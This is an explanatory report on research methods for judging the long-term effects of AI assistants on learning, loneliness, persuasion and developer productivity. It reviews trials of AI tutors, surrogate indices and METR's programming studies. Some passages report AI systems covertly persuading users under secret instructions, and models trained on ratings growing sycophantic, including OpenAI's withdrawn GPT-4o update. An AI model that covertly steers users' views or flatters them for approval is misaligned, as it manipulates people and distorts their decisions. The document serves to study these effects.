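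The studies' different lengths could explain some of the contrast between their results. In the one-week study, the relief from loneliness after each session became smaller over the week, which looks like novelty wearing off. But comparing the studies by length isn't enough to conclude that chatbots relieve loneliness at first and stop working later.

But the studies also differed in design, which could explain most of the variation in their results. The one-week study measured loneliness minutes after a conversation, when almost any pleasant activity might help. The two-week trial measured whether students became less lonely in general. The studies also compared chatbots with different alternatives, including another student, word games and a different version of the same chatbot, so their results could have differed even if they had all lasted equally long.

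Researchers can cover a longer period by following people without randomly assigning them to groups, as one 12-month study of social-chatbot use among more than 2,000 adults did. Repeated surveys can show whether people turn to chatbots before or after they become lonelier, but they cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, caused both changes. To isolate the effect of duration, researchers would need to ask the same randomly assigned groups the same questions after a week, a month and a year.

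### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both a long and a short political persuasion treatment on people from the same sample in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from three American states. After participants had four weeks to get used to the platform, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end people in one of them each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

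Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 SD (interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 SD. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This does not mean that persuasion weakens with time, because the covert group encountered very little persuasion during its eight weeks with the chatbot. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When it came up, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Since participants averaged two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, most of them probably read less about it in eight weeks than the open group did in one sitting.

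The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the gap. Among people who received one because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is presumably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

The timing of the measurements matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people in the covert group had last read an argument weeks before they were measured. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinions by 0.168 SD at first and by 0.101 SD three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22 SD in three weeks. That would still be more than six times the covert effect, so timing cannot explain most of the difference either.

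The trial provides only weak evidence on whether the effect of covert persuasion grows over time. Weekly surveys showed no clear increase. People whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot more openings to raise the subject received more than twice as many arguments as people whose conversations gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. However, even they received fewer than two arguments on average. By the fifth week, the chatbot had raised the subject with only a third of the group, and Velez and colleagues had to add economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. An assistant that steers its users more often, or for several years, might have a larger effect.

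A chatbot that covertly persuades its users might also lose them. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it. They didn't use it noticeably less during the trial, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. A longer study without payments would show whether users who sense a bias stop using the chatbot. If they do, that could limit the effect of covert persuasion more than anything about the arguments themselves.

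### Following people for longer than a product lasts

The Tennessee preschool study began in 2009 and published its sixth-grade results in 2022. By then the programme was changing. NIEER (2026), an American research institute for early education, praises the state's efforts to raise quality and calls for a new evaluation. Project STAR's results on earnings took 26 years.

AI products can change faster than researchers can study them. Google replaced the model behind its tutor during an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone. Velez and colleagues were unusually fast, taking five months from their first participant to their paper, but only because they didn't follow anyone after the treatment ended. A ten-year trial of today's assistants would give reliable results, but the products it studied would no longer be sold by the time it finished.

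Participants also drop out of long studies. In the persuasion trial, about 19% did not complete the final survey after only eight weeks. The Tennessee researchers still had records for 90% of the children in sixth grade, because the state collects test scores and attendance for every pupil in its public schools. But the state replaced its achievement test during the study, and a breakdown during the change left each group of children without scores for one year. No government keeps similar records of how lonely people are, or of how well they can write or program without an assistant.

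One response is to randomly offer some people several years of access to whatever assistant is current, and test them every few months. This would show how having assistants available affects people, but not which version was responsible. The results would be more useful to a school deciding whether pupils should use assistants at all than to a company choosing between two designs. The study would also need a comparison group that avoids assistants for years, which few people would now agree to do.

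Some findings may outlast the products because they depend more on people than on software. Pupils will forget knowledge they don't use, whichever tutor taught it. The effects of education programmes regularly fade, so a school that sees a gain after one term with an AI tutor should expect much of it to disappear within two years, unless a later test shows otherwise. It also should not assume that the rest will benefit pupils as adults, since Hart and colleagues found only a loose relationship between a programme's early effects and its effects in adulthood.

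## What goes wrong when a study measures a proxy?

A school considering an AI tutor wants its pupils to be better educated for years to come, but it cannot wait years to decide whether to use one. Researchers therefore test the pupils after a few weeks and use the score as a proxy outcome, which they measure in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Cancer researchers do the same when they check whether a tumour has shrunk instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Technology companies run most of their experiments for two weeks or less, although they care about effects that last much longer. Researchers who rely on proxies need to know when they can trust them.

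### When a proxy is valid

A proxy can correlate with the final outcome and still be misleading, because changing the proxy may not change the outcome. Heavy smokers often have yellow fingers, so yellow fingers predict lung cancer, but a soap that removed the stains would not prevent the disease.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Among people with the same value of the proxy, the final outcome must not depend on whether they received the treatment. For example, pupils who get the same test score must go on to do equally well on average, whether or not they had an AI tutor. A tutor that raised scores but also put pupils off maths would fail this condition, and judging it by scores would overstate its benefit.

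A proxy can also make a treatment look worse than it is. Smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings partly by improving non-cognitive skills, which standardized tests don't fully capture.

One early measure rarely covers every path from a treatment to a distant outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from a trial that recorded early measures but ended before anyone could observe the final outcome. The other covers people whose early measures and final outcome are both known, although nobody recorded whether they had the treatment. The researchers use the second set to calculate a prediction, which they call the surrogate index:

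μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the final outcome, S is the set of early measures, X is what researchers knew about people beforehand, such as their age, and E means the average. The index is thus the average final outcome of people with the same early measures and background. The researchers then calculate it for everyone in the trial:

estimated effect on Y = average index with the treatment − average index without it

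If the relationships are linear, researchers can calculate the forecast by multiplying the effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the prediction and adding up the results. Suppose a tutor raises maths scores by 0.20 SD and reading scores by 0.10 SD. If the weights for predicting adult earnings are 0.15 for maths and 0.10 for reading, the forecast gain in earnings is 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.04 SD.

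The method rests on three assumptions. Assignment in the trial must be random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for people's backgrounds. The early measures must together meet Prentice's condition. They must also predict the final outcome the same way in both data sets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers can ensure random assignment, but they cannot test Prentice's condition with these data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

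Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and built an index from the records of three others. Using six quarters of Riverside data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's actual nine-year effect on employment there. The estimate's standard error was also 35% smaller than with the long-term results, because the index leaves out much of what happens to people later for unrelated reasons. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in several trials.

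No such library exists for AI assistants, and building one would be harder than for job training. The comparability assumption is a particular problem because most data linking schoolwork to later success come from students who did the work themselves. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier surrogate methods estimate the long-term effects of short treatments. People may use an assistant for years, and measures from the first month cannot fully reflect what the later months will add.

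### A forecast with the wrong sign

Suppose a trial finds that an AI tool raises homework scores by 0.30 SD. In past data, each additional 1 SD in homework scores goes with 0.20 SD more learning by the end of the year. The researchers forecast a gain:

0.30 × 0.20 = +0.06 SD

But students with the tool also practise less, and the lost practice costs them 0.10 SD of learning. The true effect is a loss:

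0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 SD

A school that relied on the forecast would buy a tool that harms its students. A larger trial would only narrow the interval around +0.06 and make the school more confident in the wrong answer. The calculation also favors the tool by assuming that marks earned with AI help reflect as much learning as marks students earn alone. If the extra marks reflect no learning, the true effect is −0.10 SD.

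The researchers could have avoided the mistake by measuring practice too. Suppose the tool reduces practice by 0.50 SD, and each 1 SD of practice goes with 0.20 SD of learning among students with the same homework scores. An index combining homework scores and practice would correctly forecast an effect on learning of 0.30 × 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.20, or −0.04 SD. But this only works if the researchers think to record practice before the trial begins.

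### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students that found much the same pattern. The researchers tested two tutors based on the language model GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey. They assigned about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 to one of three groups. One group had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints but never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct answer to each problem and the mistakes that teachers expected students to make. The comparison group had only textbooks and notes.

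Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems with whatever help their group had. Everyone then took an exam with no books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and graders from outside the school marked the work. The scores come from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and are shown here out of 100.

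| | Comparison group's average | Difference with GPT Base | Difference with GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI for the two AI groups | 28 | +14 (48% higher) | +36 (127% higher) |
| Exam, without AI for anyone | 32 | −5 (17% lower) | −0.4 (no detectable difference) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.48 standard deviations (SD) but lowered exam scores by 0.19 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.35). A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that GPT Base was a great success. Practice scores were also misleading about GPT Tutor, the guided version, which more than doubled them but had an effect of −0.01 SD on exam scores (interval −0.11 to 0.08). GPT Tutor therefore avoided most or all of the harm, but there is no sign that it helped students learn.

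GPT Base may have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by saving them the effort of solving the problems. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. However, on problems where its reasoning was more often wrong, students did worse in practice but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic mistakes also lowered practice scores about as much as its logical ones, even though high school students should be able to spot bad arithmetic. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying. The messages support this, since students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, while many of those with GPT Tutor learned to attempt the problems and ask for help.

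The trial compares two whole designs, so it cannot show whether the hints or the supplied solutions protected GPT Tutor's users. The evidence of copying suggests the hints did. The exam was also a proxy. It came minutes after the practice and covered the same kinds of problem, so it does not show what students remembered a month later.

### Homework and exams outside experiments

In 2026, two much larger studies looked for a similar gap in ordinary schooling, where students choose their own AI tools. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. In June 2025, the students reported when they had started using AI. The researchers compared the change in each new user's results with the change among students who never started using it.

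Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher, and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the university entrance exam. The average loss across all users was only 7%, because many had started recently and these exams cover several years of material.

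Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20% is close to the 17% in Turkey. However, the loss in Turkey was 0.19 SD, while the loss in China was 1.4 SD, enough to move an average student to the bottom tenth. Part of this difference arises because the Chinese figure uses each student's average across seven to nine subjects, which varies only about half as much as scores in a single subject. After adjusting for this, the loss in China is still about 0.7 SD, more than three times the loss in Turkey.

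An effect this large calls for some caution, especially since the study was not randomized. A student who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying at the same time. The researchers reply that users and non-users had nearly identical scores and trends beforehand, and that only five students who weren't using AI ever had a drop this large. Loss of interest therefore probably doesn't explain the whole decline, but the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

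The study also supports the idea that AI users learn less because they practice less. About 81% of AI users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest students without AI, and the losses were concentrated in this group. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. But students chose how to use AI, so the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

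In the other study, *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. News summaries often misattribute the grades to Berkeley, where Chirikov works. He used course descriptions published before ChatGPT's release to calculate what share of each course's tasks involved writing or coding, which AI does well. He then examined whether grades rose more in courses where that share was higher.

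Chirikov's headline figure is a rise of 13 percentage points in the share of A grades, but it compares a course that consists entirely of writing and coding with a course that has neither. These tasks made up 24% of the average course, which implies a rise of about 3 points. Almost all of the increase was in courses where homework counted for more of the grade. In the others, the effect was 1.7 points and indistinguishable from zero.

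Chirikov argues that if students had learned more, grades would also have risen in courses that rely on exams. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because students who learn from doing homework with AI would also learn most in courses with the most homework. Exam scores could distinguish between the two explanations, but he had none. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that an AI model helps to compile, lists his study among those that found lower exam performance, although only the Chinese study measured exams.

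If Chirikov is right, course grades have become a worse proxy for learning just as researchers have begun using them to evaluate AI. The Maryland trial, for instance, used final course grades. When homework counts towards the grade, a trial that gives some students an assistant partly measures how well the assistant does homework.

### Tests, ratings and time

In education trials, the median effect is 0.17 standard deviations on narrow tests and 0.10 on broad ones, according to figures cited by Sims and colleagues. Narrow tests closely match what a programme taught, and researchers often write them for the study. A tutor that drills pupils in one type of equation will look better on a test of those equations than on a general maths exam.

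Most research on AI in education uses tests that researchers made themselves. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examines the studies behind two recent meta-analyses. Only 12% used standardized achievement tests, and 10% measured real-life outcomes such as course grades. One meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, detected no significant difference in AI's effects between types of measure. This is only weak evidence that the type doesn't matter, because a comparison can easily miss a difference of 0.07 SD. Ben Williamson, an education researcher, writes in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* that some reviews combine very different measures and report the result as an effect on "learning outcomes". A publisher has retracted one widely cited example, a meta-analysis of ChatGPT's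 effects on students.

Studies also commonly measure how well people perform while they have the assistant. This is a proxy when the goal is for people to learn something, or when they may later have to work without the assistant. The practice scores in Turkey were a proxy of this kind. But if a doctor will always have the assistant, their joint accuracy is close to the outcome that matters, because a patient cares about the diagnosis they reach together.

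People are also poor judges of how much an assistant has helped them. The Turkish students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better, although they had not. Experienced software developers have also misjudged whether AI made them faster. A student can tell that a practice session went smoothly, but she cannot observe how much she would have learned without help. Self-report is more useful when the outcome is a feeling, such as loneliness, but people can report how lonely they are far more reliably than whether a chatbot is the reason.

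User ratings can also mislead because people may like an assistant for the behaviour that harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, who received either flattering or less flattering AI responses about personal conflicts. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got the flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, were more willing to use it again and rated its responses as higher in quality, so a company choosing between the two versions by ratings would have picked the flattering one.

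This experiment relies on proxies too. Shortly after people read the responses, it measured what they intended to do, not whether they later made up with anyone. Some participants may also have been right about their conflicts, in which case standing firm was no mistake. But the flattering version made people surer of themselves whether or not they were right, so the higher ratings they gave it cannot be evidence that its advice was better.

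Companies often report how many people use a product and for how long. The number of users can mislead, since nearly every pupil in the Tennessee trial tried Khanmigo but most seldom wrote to it. Time spent can also mislead. Oreopoulos and Low point to what another researcher calls the "5 percent problem": the most impressive results for learning software often come from a small minority of heavy users. Because these users chose to spend that much time on it, their results are weak evidence of what would happen if other pupils did the same.

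Spending more time on something can be better or worse, depending on the activity. Chinese students who finished their homework faster learned less, but a programmer who finishes the same work faster benefits. In a month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, people who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier. Minutes of use are a sensible proxy only if researchers know what people do in those minutes and what they would otherwise have done.

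### The case for narrow tests

Sims and colleagues think researchers should use narrow tests more often because they tend to show larger effects. A trial needs about a third as many people to detect an effect of 0.17 SD as to detect one of 0.10 SD. Researchers usually prefer broad tests because they make programmes easier to compare. Sims and colleagues reply that most trials are too imprecise for such comparisons, so researchers lose little by giving up the comparisons.

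They also argue that narrow tests are better for finding out how a programme works. Hodds and colleagues, for example, tested whether students understand a mathematical proof better if they explain each step to themselves. They gave undergraduates either training in self-explanation or another activity, then a proof to read and a comprehension test on it. The training raised scores by 0.95 standard deviations. The research cost about £27,000, roughly a twentieth of the cost of a typical trial by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF). The result supports the theory that self-explanation helps people understand proofs, but it does not show that universities should teach the technique or that doing so would raise degree results.

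A cheap experiment of this kind can also avoid the cost of a large trial that fails. Before anyone paid for the two large trials of Helping Handwriting Shine, a small study of writing speed alone could have shown that the exercises didn't make children write faster.

Sims and colleagues add that the Nuffield Early Language Intervention, one of only two EEF programmes that have shown consistent benefits, is unusual in using measures closely aligned with its theory. This point is less persuasive, because close alignment might equally have made the benefits look larger than they were.

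A narrow test is justified when researchers want to know whether a mechanism works and in which direction, and when the test is fair to both groups. If only the tutored pupils have studied a topic, a test on that topic will favour them however well the tutor taught it. Rohrer and colleagues avoided this problem in a trial with 54 maths classes. All the classes did worksheets, but some had the types of problem mixed together and others had them in separate blocks. A month later, the classes with mixed worksheets scored 0.83 SD higher on a surprise test of what the worksheets covered. That effect size still cannot be compared with effects on national exams, and a school choosing between programmes would need a broader measure.

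In trials of AI, testing people without the assistant matters even more than using a broad test. The exam in Turkey was very narrow, since each question matched a practice problem, but it revealed the harm because students had to answer alone. A broad standardized test that allowed ChatGPT would probably have missed it.

### Optimizing for a proxy

A proxy can work well until someone tries to raise the score on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, and often summarize it by saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

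Suppose users' ratings of an assistant rise by one point for each point of helpfulness or flattery. Each point of helpfulness also benefits users by one point, but each point of flattery harms them by half a point because it encourages bad decisions. A company releases five versions in turn, trying to raise the rating each time.

| Version | Helpfulness | Flattery | Rating | True benefit to users |
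|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

For the first three versions, the rating matches the true benefit exactly, so at that point it would look like an excellent proxy. But making the assistant more helpful gets harder, while making it more flattering stays easy, so the company raises the rating further through flattery. The rating climbs from 3 to 7 as the benefit falls from 3 to 1. A surrogate index built on the first three versions would forecast a benefit of 7 for the fifth. Optimizing for the rating has broken the comparability assumption, because the rating no longer rises for the same reason.

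A language model can learn to flatter users without its developers intending it, because developers can train it directly on people's ratings, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

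A measure of use can also rise when people aren't using a tool more. When Khan Academy made the chat window of its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically, pupils did not write to the tutor detectably more often. If Khan Academy had judged success by the number of pupils with an open chat window, it would have recorded a huge improvement.

Better proxies also weaken under this pressure, though usually more slowly. A developer could optimize an AI tutor for scores on an unaided test, which would rule out copying during the test, and end up with a tutor that drills pupils in the questions most likely to appear. One safeguard is to keep some outcomes out of the optimization. A company could improve its tutor using practice data, but regularly test a random sample of pupils with and without the tutor, using an unaided test the developers have never seen. If practice scores kept rising while the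 difference between the two groups on the hidden test stayed the same or shrank, the company would know that practice scores had stopped being a useful guide.

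## Who can be the comparison group when most people already use AI?

To measure how its AI tutor affects pupils, a company needs a comparison group that learns without the tutor, and preferably without any other AI. Such pupils are becoming hard to find. In a drug trial, the comparison group usually can't get the drug, as one expert told Paskov and colleagues, but almost anyone in an AI trial can open an assistant on their phone.

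The experts described nine difficulties, and Paskov and colleagues rated how specific each is to language models. The usual methods still largely work for four of them. They are no longer adequate for another four: choosing what the comparison group gets, keeping that group away from AI, accounting for differences in people's skill with AI, and accounting for what participants expect of it. The only new difficulty is that the product can change during a study. The ratings are Paskov and colleagues' own judgment, and they interviewed only one person from an AI company.

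### What the comparison group gets

Suppose a student would score 60 on an exam after studying with textbooks alone, 64 with textbooks and a search engine, 66 with last year's assistant and 68 with this year's. The effect of this year's assistant is then 8, 4 or 2 points, depending on what the comparison group has. Some researchers allow that group only internet search or software without AI, while others provide a human expert.

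A school considering a ban on assistants needs the 8-point or the 4-point figure, while one that has already decided to buy an assistant and is choosing between two products needs the 2-point figure. Many trials let the comparison group carry on as usual, which now includes using AI. In a University of Maryland trial, students in the comparison courses could use ChatGPT whenever they liked, so the trial measured what an official assistant added to the unofficial ones.

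Usual practice also changes from year to year. If each year's assistant raises scores 2 points above the previous one's, five yearly trials against usual practice will each find a gain of only 2 points, even though scores have risen by 10 points in total. One of the experts called this the "boiling frog" problem.

### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

Researchers call it contamination when people in the comparison group use the tested tool or one like it. If the effect of use is the same for everyone, the damage is easy to calculate:

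difference between the groups = effect of use × (share of the treatment group using AI − share of the comparison group using AI)

Suppose using an assistant raises scores by 0.20 SD, and 90% of the treatment group and 40% of the comparison group use one. The difference between the groups will be 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.40), or 0.10 SD. If everyone in the treatment group used the assistant and nobody else did, the trial would need about 780 people. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample, so this trial needs about 3,100.

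| Comparison group using AI | Difference the trial finds | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 SD | 970 |
| 20% | 0.14 SD | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.10 SD | 3,100 |
| 60% | 0.06 SD | 8,700 |
| 80% | 0.02 SD | 78,000 |

The table assumes that 90% of the treatment group uses AI throughout. In the last row, an assistant with a respectable effect appears to have almost none, and hardly any research team could afford a trial large enough to detect the difference between the groups.

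Dividing by the difference in use, here 0.50, again recovers the effect of use. But this requires researchers to know who used AI, and people who broke the study's rules may not admit it. If 40% of the comparison group used an assistant but only 10% of the group admitted it, the researchers would divide by 0.80 and report an effect of about 0.13 SD instead of 0.20.

Even with honest answers, the recovered figure applies only to people whose AI use depended on the lottery, who make up half the participants in this example. Another 40% would have used AI in either group, and 10% in neither, so the trial gives no information about AI's effect on them. The 40% are probably the keenest users. As AI spreads, more people join them, and the trial's result applies to a shrinking and less typical minority.

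Contamination is easiest to prevent in a short laboratory session, where researchers can watch people work. A study that lasts months in a real school or office better reflects ordinary use, but it gives participants far more chances to use AI when they should not, or to get answers from colleagues who have it.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

People may also decline to join a comparison group at all, a problem that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run into. METR's first trial of AI in programming largely avoided this. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs. For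 each of 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

The study assigned tasks, rather than people, to be done with or without AI. Each developer therefore served as their own comparison, so differences in ability mattered much less. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with the Claude models of the time. Developers seem to have rarely used AI when it was not allowed, since the researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. But the comparison was not entirely free of AI, because developers could still use search engines, some of which run on AI behind the scenes.

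Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

That result is now out of date. It concerns tools from the first half of 2025 and developers who knew large, complicated projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might speed up the same developers. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Six months later, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained why they did not trust the second trial's results.

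More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some were also less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

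Withholding tasks from a trial can distort its result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, which cuts her total work from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%, even if the remaining tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

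The raw estimates that METR (2026) published look like this beside the earlier one:

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that these figures understate the speedup. This is likely, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, and those in the first trial were wrong even about whether it saved them time. We know that the later trial missed the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks where it was expected to help most, but we are only inferring that it also missed the largest gains.

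The change among the returning developers also cannot be attributed entirely to better models. The developers had more practice with AI by then, they brought different tasks, and six developers from the original group did not return. Some had also begun to run several AI agents at once and do other work while they waited, which made it hard to report how long any one task had taken.

A trial of this kind also gets more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it would cost $100 with AI and $1,000 without.

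METR has since tried using a survey instead of a comparison group that works without AI. In early 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, and it published the results in May (METR, 2026). Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median gain they reported in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as building an elaborate display of their data. METR's staff, who knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI, gave the lowest estimates of any group. A survey costs little to run, but respondents have to make the same comparison that those developers got wrong.

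METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which the comparison group used an older AI model. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its earlier Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, and because the task was fixed, participants could not choose which work to withhold from the study. But the pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI, and one programming problem may not resemble most research.

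A comparison group without AI would be even harder to arrange inside an AI company, and outsiders may not see the other evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway.

### What participants know and expect

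How much people gain from AI depends partly on their skill with it, which is changing quickly. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed would expect a complete beginner to benefit little, but perhaps a good deal after six months of practice. Suppose an assistant raises the performance of skilled users by 0.20 SD and does nothing for beginners. The same assistant would then have an average effect of 0.06 SD when 30% of the population is skilled and 0.16 SD when 80% is.

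The first figure is right for someone who wants to know what the assistant does now. A company or government deciding whether a model is safe to release may care more about the second, because people will keep learning to use the model after its release. Another expert complained that studies often confuse the two questions.

Differences in skill can also mislead within a small trial, because random assignment can easily put most of the experienced users in one group. Critics can also blame a disappointing result on participants not knowing how to use the tool. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The trial had only 16 developers, so this is not conclusive, but it makes inexperience a less likely explanation.

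Expectations are harder to deal with. In a drug trial, the comparison group can take a placebo, so that patients in both groups expect the same benefit. But people know when they are talking to an assistant. A student who expects it to help may persist with a hard problem or may stop trying, and either would change her marks, however good its answers are. Researchers can hide from the examiners which students had the assistant, as they did in the trial of Google's tutor in Sierra Leone. This prevents biased marking but does not change the students' expectations.

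Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the trial. Expectations are a problem for a researcher who wants to isolate the model's contribution, but a school might reasonably count them as part of the effect, since its pupils will have expectations too. But expectations depend on what people have heard about AI, so a result due to one year's enthusiasm or distrust may not hold the next year.

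### Paying users to stop

If nearly everyone uses AI assistants, researchers can create a comparison group by asking some users to give them up, as economists had already done with Facebook. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

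The group that stopped for one day served as the comparison. The researchers asked everyone to give up AI for at least a day, which made the two groups' experiences more alike. They hoped this would keep people from guessing what they were supposed to report, or from dropping out when they learned which group they were in. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

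| Outcome | Effect of stopping for fourteen days |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 SD |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Social support | +0.10 SD |
| Time spent socializing | +0.13 SD (not significant) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 SD (not significant) |

The approximate 95% intervals for loneliness, calculated from the paper's p-values, run from −0.19 to −0.01 SD during the two weeks and from −0.30 to −0.03 SD at the follow-up. The effect therefore seems to have lasted, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it grew. According to the abstract, people spent significantly more time socializing. The average difference over the two weeks could be due to chance, but the gap between the groups widened significantly over that time. Participants' emotional state and general well-being did not detectably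 change.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant replaces many small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In written comments at the end of the trial, 7.7% of responses from the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% described better social interactions, and about as many described little or no change. The explanation is plausible, and this trial, unlike the month-long one by MIT and OpenAI, included people without a chatbot. But the researchers did not randomly vary how much people socialized, so they cannot be sure that participants became less lonely because they saw more people.

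The participants were also an unusual group. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only those willing to stop for $40 a week. Anyone who would have demanded $400 is missing, for the same reason that METR lost its most enthusiastic developers. The trial cannot show whether these people depend on AI so heavily that stopping would change their social lives far more, or whether they get benefits from it that the participants do not.

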